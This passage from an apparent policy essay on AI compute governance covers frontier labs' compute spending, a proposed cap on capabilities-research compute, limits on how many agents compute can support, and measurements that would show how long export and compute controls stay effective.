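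Leading AI companies also use compute in ways that the size of a training run doesn't reflect. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A 10^26 run at $390 million would be about 4% of that quarter's bill. Anthropic says it trains most of its models for less than $390 million, yet it is buying chips as fast as it can, which is strong evidence that cheap training runs haven't made compute unimportant.

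Much of that compute goes to experiments and serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate their proposal with a company that devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They would have auditors verify how companies divide their chips, then cap the share for capabilities research at 15%. Such a cap applies to the experiments that produce more efficient algorithms, and finding one doesn't free a company from the cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year if it began in January 2027. They don't think that would be enough on its own.

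Compute also limits how many copies of a model a developer can run. A model with 48 billion active weights needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, so 100 H100s at 10% of their peak speed could support 2,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have supported 34 million. Better methods will let both run more agents per chip, but OpenAI could still run 17,000 times as many. That difference is enormous for an economy or an army, but 2,000 agents may be plenty for somebody who wants to break into a hospital's computers.

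### What compute can still decide

People who argue about whether compute is a lasting lever often have different purposes in mind, and the answer differs a lot between them.

| Purpose | What weakens compute controls | How long they might work |
|---|---|---|
| Stop anyone from ever having a given capability | Better algorithms, open weights, theft | A few years at most, without other measures |
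| Delay others while defences catch up | Faster algorithmic progress, distillation | Months to a few years for each capability |
| Influence who reaches new capabilities first | A rival chip supplier, research that needs few experiments | As long as research needs large experiments |
| Limit how many agents somebody can run | Cheaper inference, a rival chip supplier | Probably the longest |

A government that wants to keep its lead need not worry much about sixfold efficiency gains, since its own companies benefit most. The gains are a more serious problem if it wants to prevent a particular kind of weapon. It then has to use the delay before others can copy a dangerous capability to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, or else keep lowering its compute limits until they cover equipment that universities and small companies own. The two goals can also conflict, because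 an America that races to stay ahead will produce the dangerous capability sooner, and that delay will start sooner too.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be the efficiency gain at several fixed scales. A developer could train small models with its 2025 and 2026 methods, at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and publish how much compute each method needs to reach the same result. Davidson asks companies for a similar comparison, because the usual method mixes the effects of better algorithms and larger runs. If the gain were twofold a year at 10^22 FLOP but sixfold at 10^25, hidden clusters would be much less worrying than the three-year table implies. If the gains were equal, limits near 10^26 FLOP would not stay useful for long.

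Outsiders also need to know how much compute each leading model took to train, including reinforcement learning. They can't tell from Anthropic's "most" whether its strongest models needed 10^26 FLOP or several times that. Figures on how companies divide their chips among different uses would help show whether research still depends on large experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's compute allocation and the share of its research that AI performs, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers. A few years of audited figures from several companies could reveal a trend that one company's snapshot can't. If companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute found as many improvements as the leaders did, export controls would have little effect on who leads.

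To measure how quickly capabilities spread, somebody should record when a model first passes a dangerous test and when a developer with a hundredth of the compute first matches it. At sixfold a year, the formula predicts a lag of about two and a half years. If the lag were much shorter for developers who distil the leading models but normal for those who don't, guarding access to those models would matter more than counting chips. If both groups caught up within months, tighter control of either model access or chips would delay the spread very little.
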